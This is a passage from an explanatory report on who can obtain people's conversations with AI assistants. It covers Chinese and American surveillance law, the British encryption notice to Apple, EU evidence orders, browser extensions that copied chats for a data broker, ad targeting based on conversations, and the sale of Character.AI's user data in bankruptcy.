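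Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges every organization and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help. The Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to give technical support to the police and state security agencies. The 2021 Data Security Law also requires companies to cooperate when those agencies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. The agencies must first follow "strict approval procedures", but other officials grant the approval. None of these laws gives a foreign user notice of a demand or a way to contest it before an independent court.

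The Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without the government's permission. An American prosecutor or divorce lawyer would therefore have more trouble getting a chat from DeepSeek than from OpenAI. The woman who asked about her lease has more to fear from her husband's lawyer than from China's Ministry of State Security, so DeepSeek may be safer for her. A Taiwanese official or a Uyghur exile would have good reason to choose OpenAI instead.

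China already imposes a reporting duty of the kind Canada has threatened. Under rules in force since August 2023, if a company offering an AI assistant to the public in mainland China discovers a user doing something illegal, it must restrict the service, keep the records and report to the authorities. Political speech can be illegal there, so the duty covers much more than threats of violence.

These powers do not prove that Chinese intelligence has read DeepSeek's chats. A US House committee alleged in April 2025 that the company sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company. In June a State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek shared user information with Beijing's surveillance network. Neither the committee nor the official published a chat or an order that would confirm this. China's foreign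 ministry has said that the government never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, but this is a weak denial because the law lets agencies demand so much. DeepSeek does not appear to publish a count of government requests, so the lack of a known case is only weak evidence that none has occurred.

### What the regulators and Wiz found

European and Korean regulators investigated how DeepSeek handled personal data. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. The company answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the reply "completely insufficient" and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.

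DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025 while the country's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated the company. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had transferred users' data to firms in China and the United States without their consent. It had also sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine to improve security and the user interface. The commission saw no need to send prompts for that purpose, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10. The commission told DeepSeek to have the transferred prompts destroyed, and the app returned to Korean stores later that month.

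In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. European law allows companies to send personal data abroad only if it keeps a comparable level of protection, and the commissioner said DeepSeek had not given convincing evidence that it did. The German case concerned what Chinese agencies could do, while the Korean case documented an actual transfer, to a company rather than a spy agency.

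The only known exposure of DeepSeek chats to outsiders resulted from a security lapse rather than the use of legal powers. On January 29, 2025, the security firm Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. Two of the company's public web addresses led to the database through unusual ports, and anyone who connected could run queries from a browser. One table held more than a million log entries, dating from January 6, with chat histories in plain text, secret keys for DeepSeek's software and details of its internal systems. Wiz said an intruder could have taken full control of the database and perhaps gone further into the network.

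DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported the exposure. Wiz limited what it looked at, and nobody has publicly established whether others had already copied the logs. Any foreign intelligence service could have read them without China's help. Users can tell from a provider's home country which government can compel it, but not how well it secures their data.

DeepSeek also publishes its models for download. Someone who runs one on a personal computer, or uses it through an American hosting company, sends no prompts to DeepSeek. The Chinese laws apply to the data and the company that holds them, so a model's Chinese origin does not by itself bring prompts under those laws.

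### Section 702 and users outside the United States

American law protects foreigners abroad much less than it protects people in the United States. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies collect these foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit their procedures to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which normally sits in secret. Once the court approves them, the agencies can choose targets themselves for up to a year.

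Under Section 702 of FISA, US intelligence agencies may target a person they reasonably believe is a foreigner abroad if they expect to obtain foreign intelligence, which includes information about foreign affairs. They need not suspect the person of a crime. A trade official's draft negotiating position could qualify as foreign intelligence. The agencies identify targets by details such as an e-mail address or telephone number, which people also use to open accounts with AI assistants. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a briefing by the privacy community anoni.net.

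Section 702 of FISA almost certainly covers AI providers, because it applies to companies that provide electronic communications, or that store or process data for the public. Anthropic tells users that the government can use FISA to request both content and non-content data. Some doubt remains because Section 702 borrows some of its definitions from the Stored Communications Act, and Judge Corley declined to assume that this act applies to ChatGPT.

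Congress widened Section 702 in 2024 to include almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Goitein (2026), in testimony for the Brennan Center for Justice, warned that the change covers a "dizzying range" of American companies and organizations. The Justice Department promised in 2024 to use it narrowly, reportedly for data centers. But the law's wording would also cover an AI provider that a court had ruled was outside the older definitions, or the cloud company that hosts the provider's servers.

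When an agency collects a foreign target's e-mail, it also obtains messages from any Americans who wrote to that person. Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, says in a fact sheet that an American's information enters the database only if a target is talking to or about that American. A chat with an assistant usually involves no second person, so the agency would not obtain an American's own questions to Claude this way. But if a target connects a mailbox to an assistant, the chat log may include years of other people's e-mails. Someone in Ohio could end up in the database because a targeted colleague in Brussels asked ChatGPT to summarize their correspondence.

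Once the data are in the database, FBI agents can search them for an American's name without a warrant. The FBI counted 119,383 such searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. The intelligence director's report described the 34% increase from 2024 to 2025 as slight. Goitein adds that the FBI has failed to track all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

### A repealed law that still operates

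Congress had set an expiry date for Section 702, and the power lapsed on June 12, 2026. The House had failed to pass a short extension the day before, as Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reported. The extension failed partly because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily, which lost the law much of its Democratic support, according to Sledge (2026) in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

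Collection under Section 702 still continues because the secret court reportedly approved another year of surveillance in March, and existing orders stay valid until they expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. According to the Brennan Center, the last day is March 17, 2027. Until then, a provider that refuses a directive risks a contempt ruling, and the law still protects it from customers' lawsuits if it complies. An AI company that had received no directive before June might argue that the agencies can't issue it a new one, but it would probably lose because the authorization behind the directive is still in force.

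If Congress does nothing before March, the agencies will generally need a court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could still get an order for a spy's ChatGPT account, but might not be able to get one for the trade official's. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to prepare an executive order to fill the gap "if necessary".

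The administration wants the section restored and says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. Several senior members of both parties hope to renew it before the new Congress takes office in January, possibly as part of the annual defense bill. Over 25 civil liberties groups object to using the defense bill. They want to require a warrant for searches about Americans and stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need an order to get. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include the section in the bill.

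Foreign users of assistants have little stake in the warrant dispute. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that the proposed warrant would cover only Americans' communications, so agencies could still search a German's or a Korean's chats without one. The bill S. 3893 might matter more to them, because it would also narrow the definition of companies that agencies can compel.

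### National security letters and Anthropic's band

The FBI can send a company a national security letter without asking a judge. A senior official certifies that the information sought is relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying, and the letter usually forbids the company to reveal the request. The FBI can use the letter to find out who owns an account and how long they have had it, but not what they wrote. It can use these letters for Americans as well as foreigners.

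The legal basis for sending national security letters to AI providers is weaker than the basis for surveillance under Section 702. The statute behind the letters applies to providers of electronic communication services, and Congress did not give it the broader definition of a provider that it added to Section 702 in 2024. If other judges went further than Judge Corley and held that the Stored Communications Act does not cover chatbots, an AI provider could argue that the FBI has no power to send it these letters.

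Anthropic reports that in 2024 it received "0-99" national security letters, orders and directives, targeting 0 to 99 accounts. US federal law lets companies under a gag order publish such figures only in broad bands, and they must wait a year to use the narrowest one. The figure combines letters requesting a name with FISA orders that can cover every conversation.

This report would look the same whether Anthropic had received no secret demands or 99. A company that has received none may say so, but if it later switched to reporting a range, the change would reveal its first demand. A cautious company might therefore report a range from the start. Readers also cannot tell whether intelligence agencies approach Anthropic more or less often than the police do.

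### Britain's order to Apple

British ministers have targeted the design of a product. Under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to help with investigations. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the notice. The authorities need a separate warrant to read a particular person's data. The company must not disclose that it has received a notice.

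The best-known notice concerns iCloud, where many iPhone users keep backups and photographs. Apple normally holds the keys, so it can decrypt the data if it receives a warrant. In 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys for most iCloud data only on the user's devices. When the setting is on, Apple can decrypt only mail, contacts and calendars, whose keys it still holds.

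In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to maintain access to customers' data. Court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* indicate that the order covered iCloud customers worldwide and required Apple to remove encryption where "reasonably practicable". The Washington Post revealed the order in February. Apple then stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new users in Britain and said that existing users would have to turn it off themselves. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, judges that this effectively amounted to compliance. If the order did apply worldwide, though, withdrawing the feature in one country can't have fully satisfied it.

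Apple also took the government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court for national security cases. The Home Office wanted even the existence of the claim kept secret. The tribunal refused in April 2025 (Singh and Johnson 2025), which is why the public knows that Apple sued. American officials objected that the order would expose Americans' data. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the order.

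The Financial Times reported in October that the Home Office had issued a second order in September, this time aimed at British users. Days later, the tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because of a "change in circumstances". A separate claim by the campaign groups Privacy International and Liberty continued. Apple brought a new claim in July 2026.

On November 19, 2026, Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson (2026) rejected the government's argument that confirming the Apple technical capability notice would harm national security. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), they inferred that the government had authorized the briefings behind the newspaper reports, so enemies would learn little from an official confirmation. They accepted that publishing the notice itself could do damage. Nine months earlier, the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department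 (Home Office)* (2026) had allowed the Home Office to neither confirm nor deny the notice when answering a freedom of information request.

The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple questions whether ministers can use the act to regulate the security a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with human rights more than its purpose justifies. The parties expect a hearing in the first half of 2027. New users in Britain still can't turn on Advanced Data Protection. On the day of the judgment, Apple had not yet set a deadline for existing users to turn it off.

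Two members of the US Congress, Ron Wyden and Warren Davidson, told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice president and attorney general on its challenge but had forbidden the company to discuss the details with Congress.

A government spokesperson defended the notice by comparing it to a judge's permission to enter a criminal's home or open a parcel, and said it "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". The comparison fits a warrant better than the notice, because a warrant to search one house doesn't affect the neighbors, whereas Apple's withdrawal of its stronger encryption affected everyone in Britain who had not already turned it on. The government has a real grievance, since a judge's warrant is useless if only the suspect holds the key. But neither side has published figures on how many investigations failed for this reason, so it is hard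 to tell whether the loss to millions of customers was proportionate.

### A notice for an assistant with encrypted memory

British authorities would not need an order like the one Apple received to obtain chats from most assistants, because the provider can already read them. They can send some warrants directly to American companies under an agreement in force since 2022. A notice could still require the provider to build a system that delivers a suspect's chats quickly and in a usable form. Such a notice would matter much more if the provider encrypted the assistant's memories with keys held only on the user's devices.

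Britain's Investigatory Powers Act probably covers AI assistants. It applies to telecommunications services, and its definition of a communication includes signals between "a person and a thing". A question typed to a chatbot fits this definition more easily than it fits the American act of 1986.

The Home Secretary could ask the provider to keep a key to the encrypted memories its assistant stores about every British user. The provider could refuse and switch off encrypted memory in Britain instead, as Apple did with its encrypted backups. Either way, the authorities could use a warrant to read those memories, such as a note about leaving in March, and a thief who got into the provider's systems might read them too.

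A narrower order might require the provider to send one suspect an altered app that copies the memory out when the phone decrypts it for the model. Such a change would be harder to hide if protected hardware in a data center decrypted the memory instead and the phone could check which software runs there. The provider could then argue that the order was not reasonably practicable. Officials might respond by demanding a change to the check as well. No British court has publicly decided whether a notice can require that.

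Under a 2024 amendment, Britain's Home Secretary can require selected companies to give advance warning of changes that would reduce lawful access. Officials could therefore object to encrypted memory before its launch, without users ever knowing it had been planned. A company that asks for a review of a notice generally has to leave existing access in place during the review.

The order to Apple already affects some chats indirectly. An iCloud backup can include conversations that an assistant's app saves on the phone, if the app allows iOS to back them up. Apple can decrypt the backups of British users who don't have Advanced Data Protection.

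### European orders for evidence across borders

Since August 18, 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has allowed investigators in one EU country to demand data directly from a provider's office or legal representative in another. Before this, a French judge who wanted data from a company in Ireland normally had to go through the Irish authorities. The regulation serves criminal investigations, not intelligence gathering, and Denmark does not take part.

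A prosecutor can approve an order for subscriber details. A judge must approve an order for content, and the offense must generally carry a maximum sentence of at least three years, though some crimes, such as child abuse and certain cybercrimes, are exempt from that threshold. The provider has ten days to answer, or eight hours in an emergency. Investigators can also order the provider to preserve data for 60 days while they prepare a request. The authority that issues a production order must inform the user but can delay doing so to protect the investigation, and the provider must keep the order confidential.

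When an order seeks content, the issuing authority usually has to notify the country where the provider has its office. That country can object on grounds such as press freedom or a serious threat to fundamental rights. The authority doesn't have to notify it if the crime took place in the issuing country and the suspect lives there. French investigators could therefore order OpenAI's Irish company to hand over a Paris resident's conversations for a crime in France without any Irish official reviewing the order first.

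Whether the regulation covers assistants depends on its definition of a service. The definition includes services that let users communicate with each other, and services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component". A chatbot that stored nothing would fall outside the second category. ChatGPT looks much more like a storage service because it keeps chats, files and memories, though OpenAI could argue that people use it for the answers and that storage is secondary. Its group chats fit the first category fairly clearly. No court appears to have ruled on the question.

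American law may keep OpenAI from handing over content even if the regulation applies. The Stored Communications Act generally bars American providers from giving content to a foreign government that has no agreement with the United States, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. OpenAI could ask a court in the issuing country to review an order that conflicts with American law. That objection will be much weaker if judges decide that the act doesn't cover ChatGPT.

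The regulation does not require providers to decrypt data. If only the user's devices held the keys to an assistant's memory, a French judge who ordered the provider to hand over the stored file would receive it encrypted.

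## Browser extensions that copied chats for a data broker

A provider can encrypt a chat on its way to the data center, but the user still types and reads it as plain text, usually in a web browser. Extensions, the small programs people add to a browser to block ads or save passwords, can often read the same page. In December 2025 the security firm Koi reported that a free extension called Urban VPN Proxy was copying its users' conversations with AI assistants. A VPN sends a user's traffic through another company's computers, and many people install one for privacy.

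Urban VPN Proxy had 6 million users on Chrome and 1.3 million on Microsoft Edge. Koi found the same code in a second VPN, an ad blocker and a security tool from the same publisher. The user counts for all four products in both stores add up to about 8.03 million. Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) gives a figure of more than seven million for Urban VPN Proxy alone.

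Nobody outside the company knows how many people's chats it copied. Koi's count of 8 million includes some people twice because they had two of the extensions. It also includes people who never opened an assistant and leaves out people who had already removed the extension. Even if all 8 million used ChatGPT, they would have been about 1% of its weekly users at the time.

### How the code read a conversation

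The copying began on July 9, 2025, with version 5.5.0. Chrome and Edge update extensions automatically, so people who had installed a VPN received the new code without doing anything. Koi says the code targeted ten assistants but names eight: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI.

When a user opened one of these sites, the extension inserted a script written for that site into the page. Web pages send and receive data mainly through two browser functions, fetch and XMLHttpRequest. The script wrapped both in its own code, so every request and reply passed through the extension first. The browser encrypts requests after the page calls these functions and decrypts replies before the page receives them, so the script could read both sides of the conversation. If the assistant had encrypted messages itself inside the page, this method would have failed, but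 an extension with access to the page can also copy the text on the screen.

The script collected the prompts, the replies, the times, an identifier for each conversation, and the names of the assistant and model. Another part of the extension compressed this data and sent it to Urban VPN's servers. This happened even when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension. If the woman who asked about her lease had Urban VPN installed, deleting the chat from ChatGPT would not have deleted Urban VPN's copy.

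### What the company and the browser stores told users

Urban VPN advertised a feature called "AI protection", which warned people before they sent an e-mail address or phone number to a chatbot. Koi found that the extension copied chats even when this feature was switched off. The consent prompt for new users listed "ChatAI communication" among the things the extension processed to protect them. But the developer wrote in its privacy policy, "We also disclose the AI prompts for marketing analytics purposes." In the Chrome Web Store, however, it declared that it did not sell users' data to third parties outside approved uses.

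Malwarebytes describes this collection as technically disclosed but so far from what users expect that most would never knowingly agree to it. Calling it disclosed is too generous in the case of people who installed the extension before July 2025, because according to Koi they never saw the updated prompt.

Google had given Urban VPN Proxy a "Featured" badge. Google says its staff review every extension before awarding the badge, and its rules forbid developers from passing user data to data brokers. Koi concludes that the reviewers either missed the code or saw no problem with it. Alternatively, they may have awarded the badge before July and not looked closely at the update. The extension was still in the store, with its badge, when Koi published its findings.

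### Similar extensions in 2026

Security researchers call this technique "prompt poaching". The security company Expel handled several dozen cases in about a month, according to its *On the radar*, published in March 2026. Some of the extensions were copies of legitimate ones. Others, like Urban VPN, began collecting chats after they had built up a user base.

The largest openly malicious case involved two extensions that posed as AI assistants and had more than 900,000 downloads. One had a Featured badge, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026). Researchers reported both extensions, which are no longer in the store. Microsoft, apparently describing the same campaign, saw activity in more than 20,000 organizations, which suggests that the copied chats included a lot of company business.

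Smaller cases followed in the summer. In June researchers found two ad blockers with about 90,000 users that recorded chats on eight AI platforms. Their consent option was called "Enhanced Protection" and did not mention AI chats, according to Notebookcheck. In July the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал, in *Шпион в браузере* (2026), reported that a prompt-improvement extension with about 100,000 users had taken conversations from nine platforms.

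Established companies collect chats this way too. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security firm Secure Annex found the practice in extensions from two market research companies, Similarweb and Sensor Tower. Similarweb's extension has 1 million users, and Sensor Tower's Stayfocusd has 600,000. Similarweb began collecting chats in May 2025 and added a full notice to its terms of service on January 1, 2026. The notice makes it more open about the practice than Urban VPN, but Similarweb acknowledges in its terms that it cannot guarantee the removal of all personal data.

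### What buyers can get

Urban VPN's operator is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker. Secure Annex had already documented that BiScience collects the browsing histories of millions of people and sells products based on them. Koi writes that the AI conversations were sold too. It observed chats arriving at Urban VPN's own servers, but its evidence that they were then sold is the privacy policy.

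The policy counts AI prompts and replies as part of users' "Browsing Data". It also says Urban VPN shares "Web Browsing Data" with BiScience, which uses the raw data to create "insights" for business partners. If the two terms mean the same thing, BiScience receives whole conversations. BiScience's customers might receive the conversations too, or only statistics, such as how often people ask about a brand of running shoe. An advertiser could use either, for example to learn whether ChatGPT recommends a competitor. Koi does not name any customers or give a price.

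A broker can also sell a record that someone used an assistant, even if the broker has none of the conversation. The table shows how much the difference between such a record and the conversation itself would matter to the woman with the lease.

| Record | What it could reveal about her | Evidence that others receive or buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing history | She opened ChatGPT late one evening | BiScience sells products based on such data, according to Koi |
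| Title of the chat | She asked about ending a lease after a separation | Trackers received chat titles on 21 of 42 chatbot sites |
| Prompts and replies | She has seen a lawyer, her husband doesn't know, and she may leave in March | Urban VPN received them and its policy describes passing them on, but Koi did not observe a sale |

The figure for chat titles comes from *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026), which examined general chatbots and others for health, law and education, and traced each flow of data to the user action that triggered it. Nine of the 42 sites sent trackers the exact text of users' prompts. The sites' owners had installed the trackers to measure traffic or advertising, so users could lose control of a chat without installing any extension. A tracking company that receives a prompt doesn't necessarily sell it.

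A browsing record can occasionally expose a whole conversation. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied nine leading assistants in *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* and found that some gave conversations permanent web addresses that anyone could open. A tracker that received such an address could read everything on the page.

Buyers could often tell whose chat they had. According to Koi, BiScience's browsing data include a lasting identifier for each device. If the chats carried the same identifier, a buyer could link them to records of the user's visits to an employer's staff portal or their own profile page. Bekos and colleagues found that many chatbot sites also sent users' e-mail addresses to trackers. Removing these identifiers would help only partly, because what people write can also identify them.

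### Buying data without a warrant

American police may be able to buy a broker's copy of a conversation instead of getting a warrant for OpenAI's copy. The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications and storage providers can give the government, but it probably doesn't cover a broker that got the chat from a browser extension. Agencies also argue that buying data on the open market is not a search under the Fourth Amendment.

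Buying chats from a data broker would be much more useful for a reverse search than for investigating a particular suspect, whose chats the broker probably wouldn't have. An agency with a database of prompts could look for everyone who had typed a certain phrase, as investigators did in Maine, but without a judge to limit the search or a provider to object to it.

US agencies already buy personal data in bulk. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Calls on Congress to Stop Government Mass Surveillance* describes purchases of mobile phone location data and billions of airline ticketing records. Neither example includes chats. State attorneys general wrote in a joint letter to Congress on March 23, 2026, that agencies are also acquiring AI tools to mine such datasets (Colorado Attorney General, 2026). Those tools would make a large collection of conversations much easier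 to search.

### Whether *Chatrie* covers purchases

In *Chatrie*, the case about Google's location data, the Supreme Court did not rule on government purchases of such data, but Laperruque and Ringrose argue that its reasoning about ordinary phone use should apply to purchases too. Someone whose flashlight app secretly sells their movements has shared them even less deliberately than Chatrie, who had turned Location History on. Laperruque and Ringrose see little sense in making legal protection depend on whether the government paid for the data.

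This argument applies well to chats copied by an extension. People install a VPN to keep others from watching them, and Urban VPN's earliest users had not agreed to anything about chats. A government lawyer could point to the consent prompt when arguing against later users.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) argues that the location data it buys raises no Fourth Amendment problem because the records are tied to a phone's advertising ID, not its number. Laperruque and Ringrose call this "spurious" because the IDs can be traced to people. The argument would be even weaker for chats, which may contain the user's name.

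A better argument for the government is that buying data compels nobody. Google gave up Chatrie's data because police had a warrant, whereas a broker sells willingly, and courts generally allow police to look at what a private party has already found on its own. But the Supreme Court held in 1964 that a hotel clerk could not consent to a search of a guest's room. A judge would have to decide whether a broker is more like a private party sharing what it has already found, or a clerk who can open a guest's room but can't consent to a search of it.

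That decision could take years. Agencies keep their purchases secret, so the people affected rarely know they have anything to challenge. Laperruque and Ringrose think Congress could act faster.

### Bills in Congress

In March 2026, U.S. senators Ron Wyden, Mike Lee and two colleagues introduced the broadest proposal, the *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*. It would bar federal law enforcement from obtaining Americans' personal data "in exchange for anything of value", and courts could not admit data that agencies bought in violation of the ban. The ban would cover anonymized data that could be linked to a person or household when combined with other data. It would also cover identifiers tied to a device, which would defeat ICE's argument about advertising IDs.

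One of the ban's exceptions lets an agency buy a dataset that mixes Americans' data with foreigners' if the agency cannot reasonably separate them. The chats Urban VPN collected might well qualify. The agency would have to delete any data it could identify as Americans', and in most cases could not search the rest for a particular American. State and local police could keep buying data and would only have to report each year how much they spent and what kinds of data they bought.

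A separate part of the bill would require federal agencies to get a warrant before compelling disclosure of an instruction that someone gives to a "chat bot", or of the reply. The bill would also extend the rules on compelled disclosure to a broader class of online services, which would probably settle whether those rules cover ChatGPT in federal investigations. State police would stay under the 1986 rules. A summary from the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *The Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, presents both the warrant rule and the purchase ban as protections for Americans' data. Each would be much weaker without the other. For example, without the purchase ban, an agency that needed a warrant for OpenAI's copy of a chat could still buy the broker's copy.

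A House bill dated July 9, posted by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), would require any government body to get a warrant under the wiretap law before compelling a chatbot provider to produce chat logs, but the clause does not restrict government purchases of those logs. A wiretap warrant is harder to get than an ordinary search warrant because investigators normally have to show a judge that other methods have failed or would be likely to fail.

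Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Mary Gay Scanlon would restrict the sellers instead. They propose extending a planned ban on selling health and location data to cover information that people give to AI services, according to eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026). The ban would also stop insurers, advertisers and foreign governments from buying the data legally. But a question about leaving a husband is neither health nor location data, so companies might still be able to sell it.

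The Senate referred Wyden and Lee's bill to its Judiciary Committee. The sponsors had hoped to trade their reforms for the renewal of Section 702, the foreign surveillance power that lapsed in June. In his office's *Lee Introduces Bipartisan Government Surveillance Reform Act*, Lee said Congress should enact warrant requirements "in exchange for reauthorizing Section 702". If Congress renews the section without a ban on purchases, the ban's supporters will lose their best leverage.

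## Advertising and bankruptcy: what companies do with the chats they hold

Urban VPN had to copy chats from other companies' web pages, but an AI provider already has its users' chats and can make money from them without giving anyone a copy. If it sells advertising, old conversations may help it choose which ads to show, so deleting them could reduce its revenue. If better targeting earned an extra dollar a year from each of 100 million people who see its ads, the provider would make an extra $100 million a year.

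### Ads chosen from conversations

Meta announced in October 2025 that it would start using people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on its apps. Someone who had talked about hiking might see hiking groups and ads for boots. OpenAI began testing ads below ChatGPT's answers in February 2026. The table gives the terms the two companies first announced.

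| | Meta, from December 16, 2025 | ChatGPT, from February 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Text and voice conversations with Meta AI, added to what Meta already knows from its apps | The current conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads |
| Memory | No separate exemption | Counts if the user has memory and ad personalization on |
| Excluded topics | Religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs, union membership | No ads near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics |
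| Who sees the ads | Users in most countries, but not in the EU, Britain or South Korea | Adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans |
| What advertisers receive | Performance reports that do not identify users | Totals, such as views and clicks |
| How to refuse | Don't use Meta AI; ad settings can only reduce some topics | Turn off personalization, pay for a higher plan, or accept fewer free messages |

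OpenAI gives users more choice. But if they turn off only personalization, ChatGPT can still match an ad to the conversation on the screen.

Excluding these topics would do little to protect the woman who asked about her lease. Leaving a husband is not on Meta's list, and ChatGPT might treat her message as an ordinary question about housing. Either company could show her an ad for movers. On a tablet she shares with her husband, that ad could reveal her plan to leave, even though the advertiser never learned her name.

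A company has to analyze sensitive chats to keep ads away from them. Its software must, for example, recognize that a conversation is about a miscarriage. The company may then discard that label or keep it for other purposes, such as safety.

An outsider could test whether sensitive chats are excluded from ad targeting by setting up pairs of new accounts, asking the same everyday questions on both, and adding questions about debt or illness on one. If the ads differed consistently across many pairs, the sensitive chats would be the likely cause. The test could not detect inferences that the company stored but did not use for ads.

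### Selling an audience instead of the data

Meta and OpenAI both say they do not sell people's conversations to advertisers. They sell access to an audience instead. An advertiser on ChatGPT supplies an ad and OpenAI decides who sees it, whereas a data broker's customer receives records and can keep, combine or resell them. OpenAI's approach protects users better, and it also benefits the company, which can charge for the same knowledge repeatedly.

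The separation between chats and advertisers fails in one common situation, when someone clicks an ad targeted by topic. Suppose a divorce lawyer pays for an ad that appears only in conversations about marital separation. The lawyer doesn't know who has seen it, but when someone clicks, the lawyer's website receives that person's internet address and perhaps a cookie from an earlier visit, and the lawyer can infer what they were discussing. If they fill in a contact form, the lawyer also has their name.

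Subscription revenue gives companies less reason to sell advertising. OpenAI kept ads off its Plus and Pro plans, and Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would stay ad-free. But a company funded by subscriptions can still want the chats for training. In 2025 Anthropic began asking people with consumer accounts, including paid ones, whether it could train its models on their chats. If they agree, it may keep the data for up to five years.

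A company can also change its policy on advertising. In 2024, Sam Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI, and less than two years later the company began testing them. By then, people had confided in ChatGPT, and their chat histories could make the ads more profitable.

### The Character.AI auction

A provider that runs out of money may have little to sell besides its users' chats. On Character.AI, people talk to invented characters, some of which pose as therapists or doctors. The service had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and sought to sell or license nearly everything it owned (Character.AI, 2026, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*).

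In mid-November Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the lead bidder for the app and its users' chats. The bidder offered $10 million, and its contract named no parent company or investors. Character.AI later disclosed that a New York investment firm, Octave Advisors, was behind the bid, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The purchase also included Character.AI's accounts with advertising networks, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*.

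The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, which they said covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The chats came with internet addresses and with risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with a "therapist". The buyer would have no duty to delete a user's data on request, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026).

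Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million. The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a license to some of Character.ai's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling user data "to a data buyer". It said the data would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, but that under-18s' accounts and data would not move.

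The court has not yet approved either deal. It has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete both sales around December 31.

Leaving out the children's data improves on the terms the states objected to, but it will probably miss some children. A 15-year-old who gave a false birth date may have an adult account. The company also does not explain in its statement what happens to chats that an 18-year-old wrote at 16.

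The buyer will also receive the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, argues that the company may have built them from data it had no right to collect, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether this happened. If Character.AI trained a model on children's chats, withholding the chats from the buyer would not remove what the model had learned from them. But users may leave a bankrupt service during a pause, and creditors would then recover less.

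Without the minors' accounts, about 19 million US accounts remain. Even if the brand, app and models were worth nothing, the bid would be about $1.70 per account. A data broker or foreign intelligence service could find it cheaper to buy a failing provider through a shell company than to break into a healthy one. There is no evidence that this happened here, but the states had to object to a bidder whose owners they did not know. Since April 2025, a US rule has barred sales of some kinds of bulk data, including health data, to buyers tied to China, Russia and a few other countries. The rule does not list chats, though a therapy conversation might count as health data.

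### How bankruptcy law treats customer data

When an American company files for bankruptcy, its property, including any customer database, becomes an estate from which creditors hope to recover their money. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code lets the company sell assets with a judge's approval, usually "free and clear", meaning the buyer takes them without the seller's debts.

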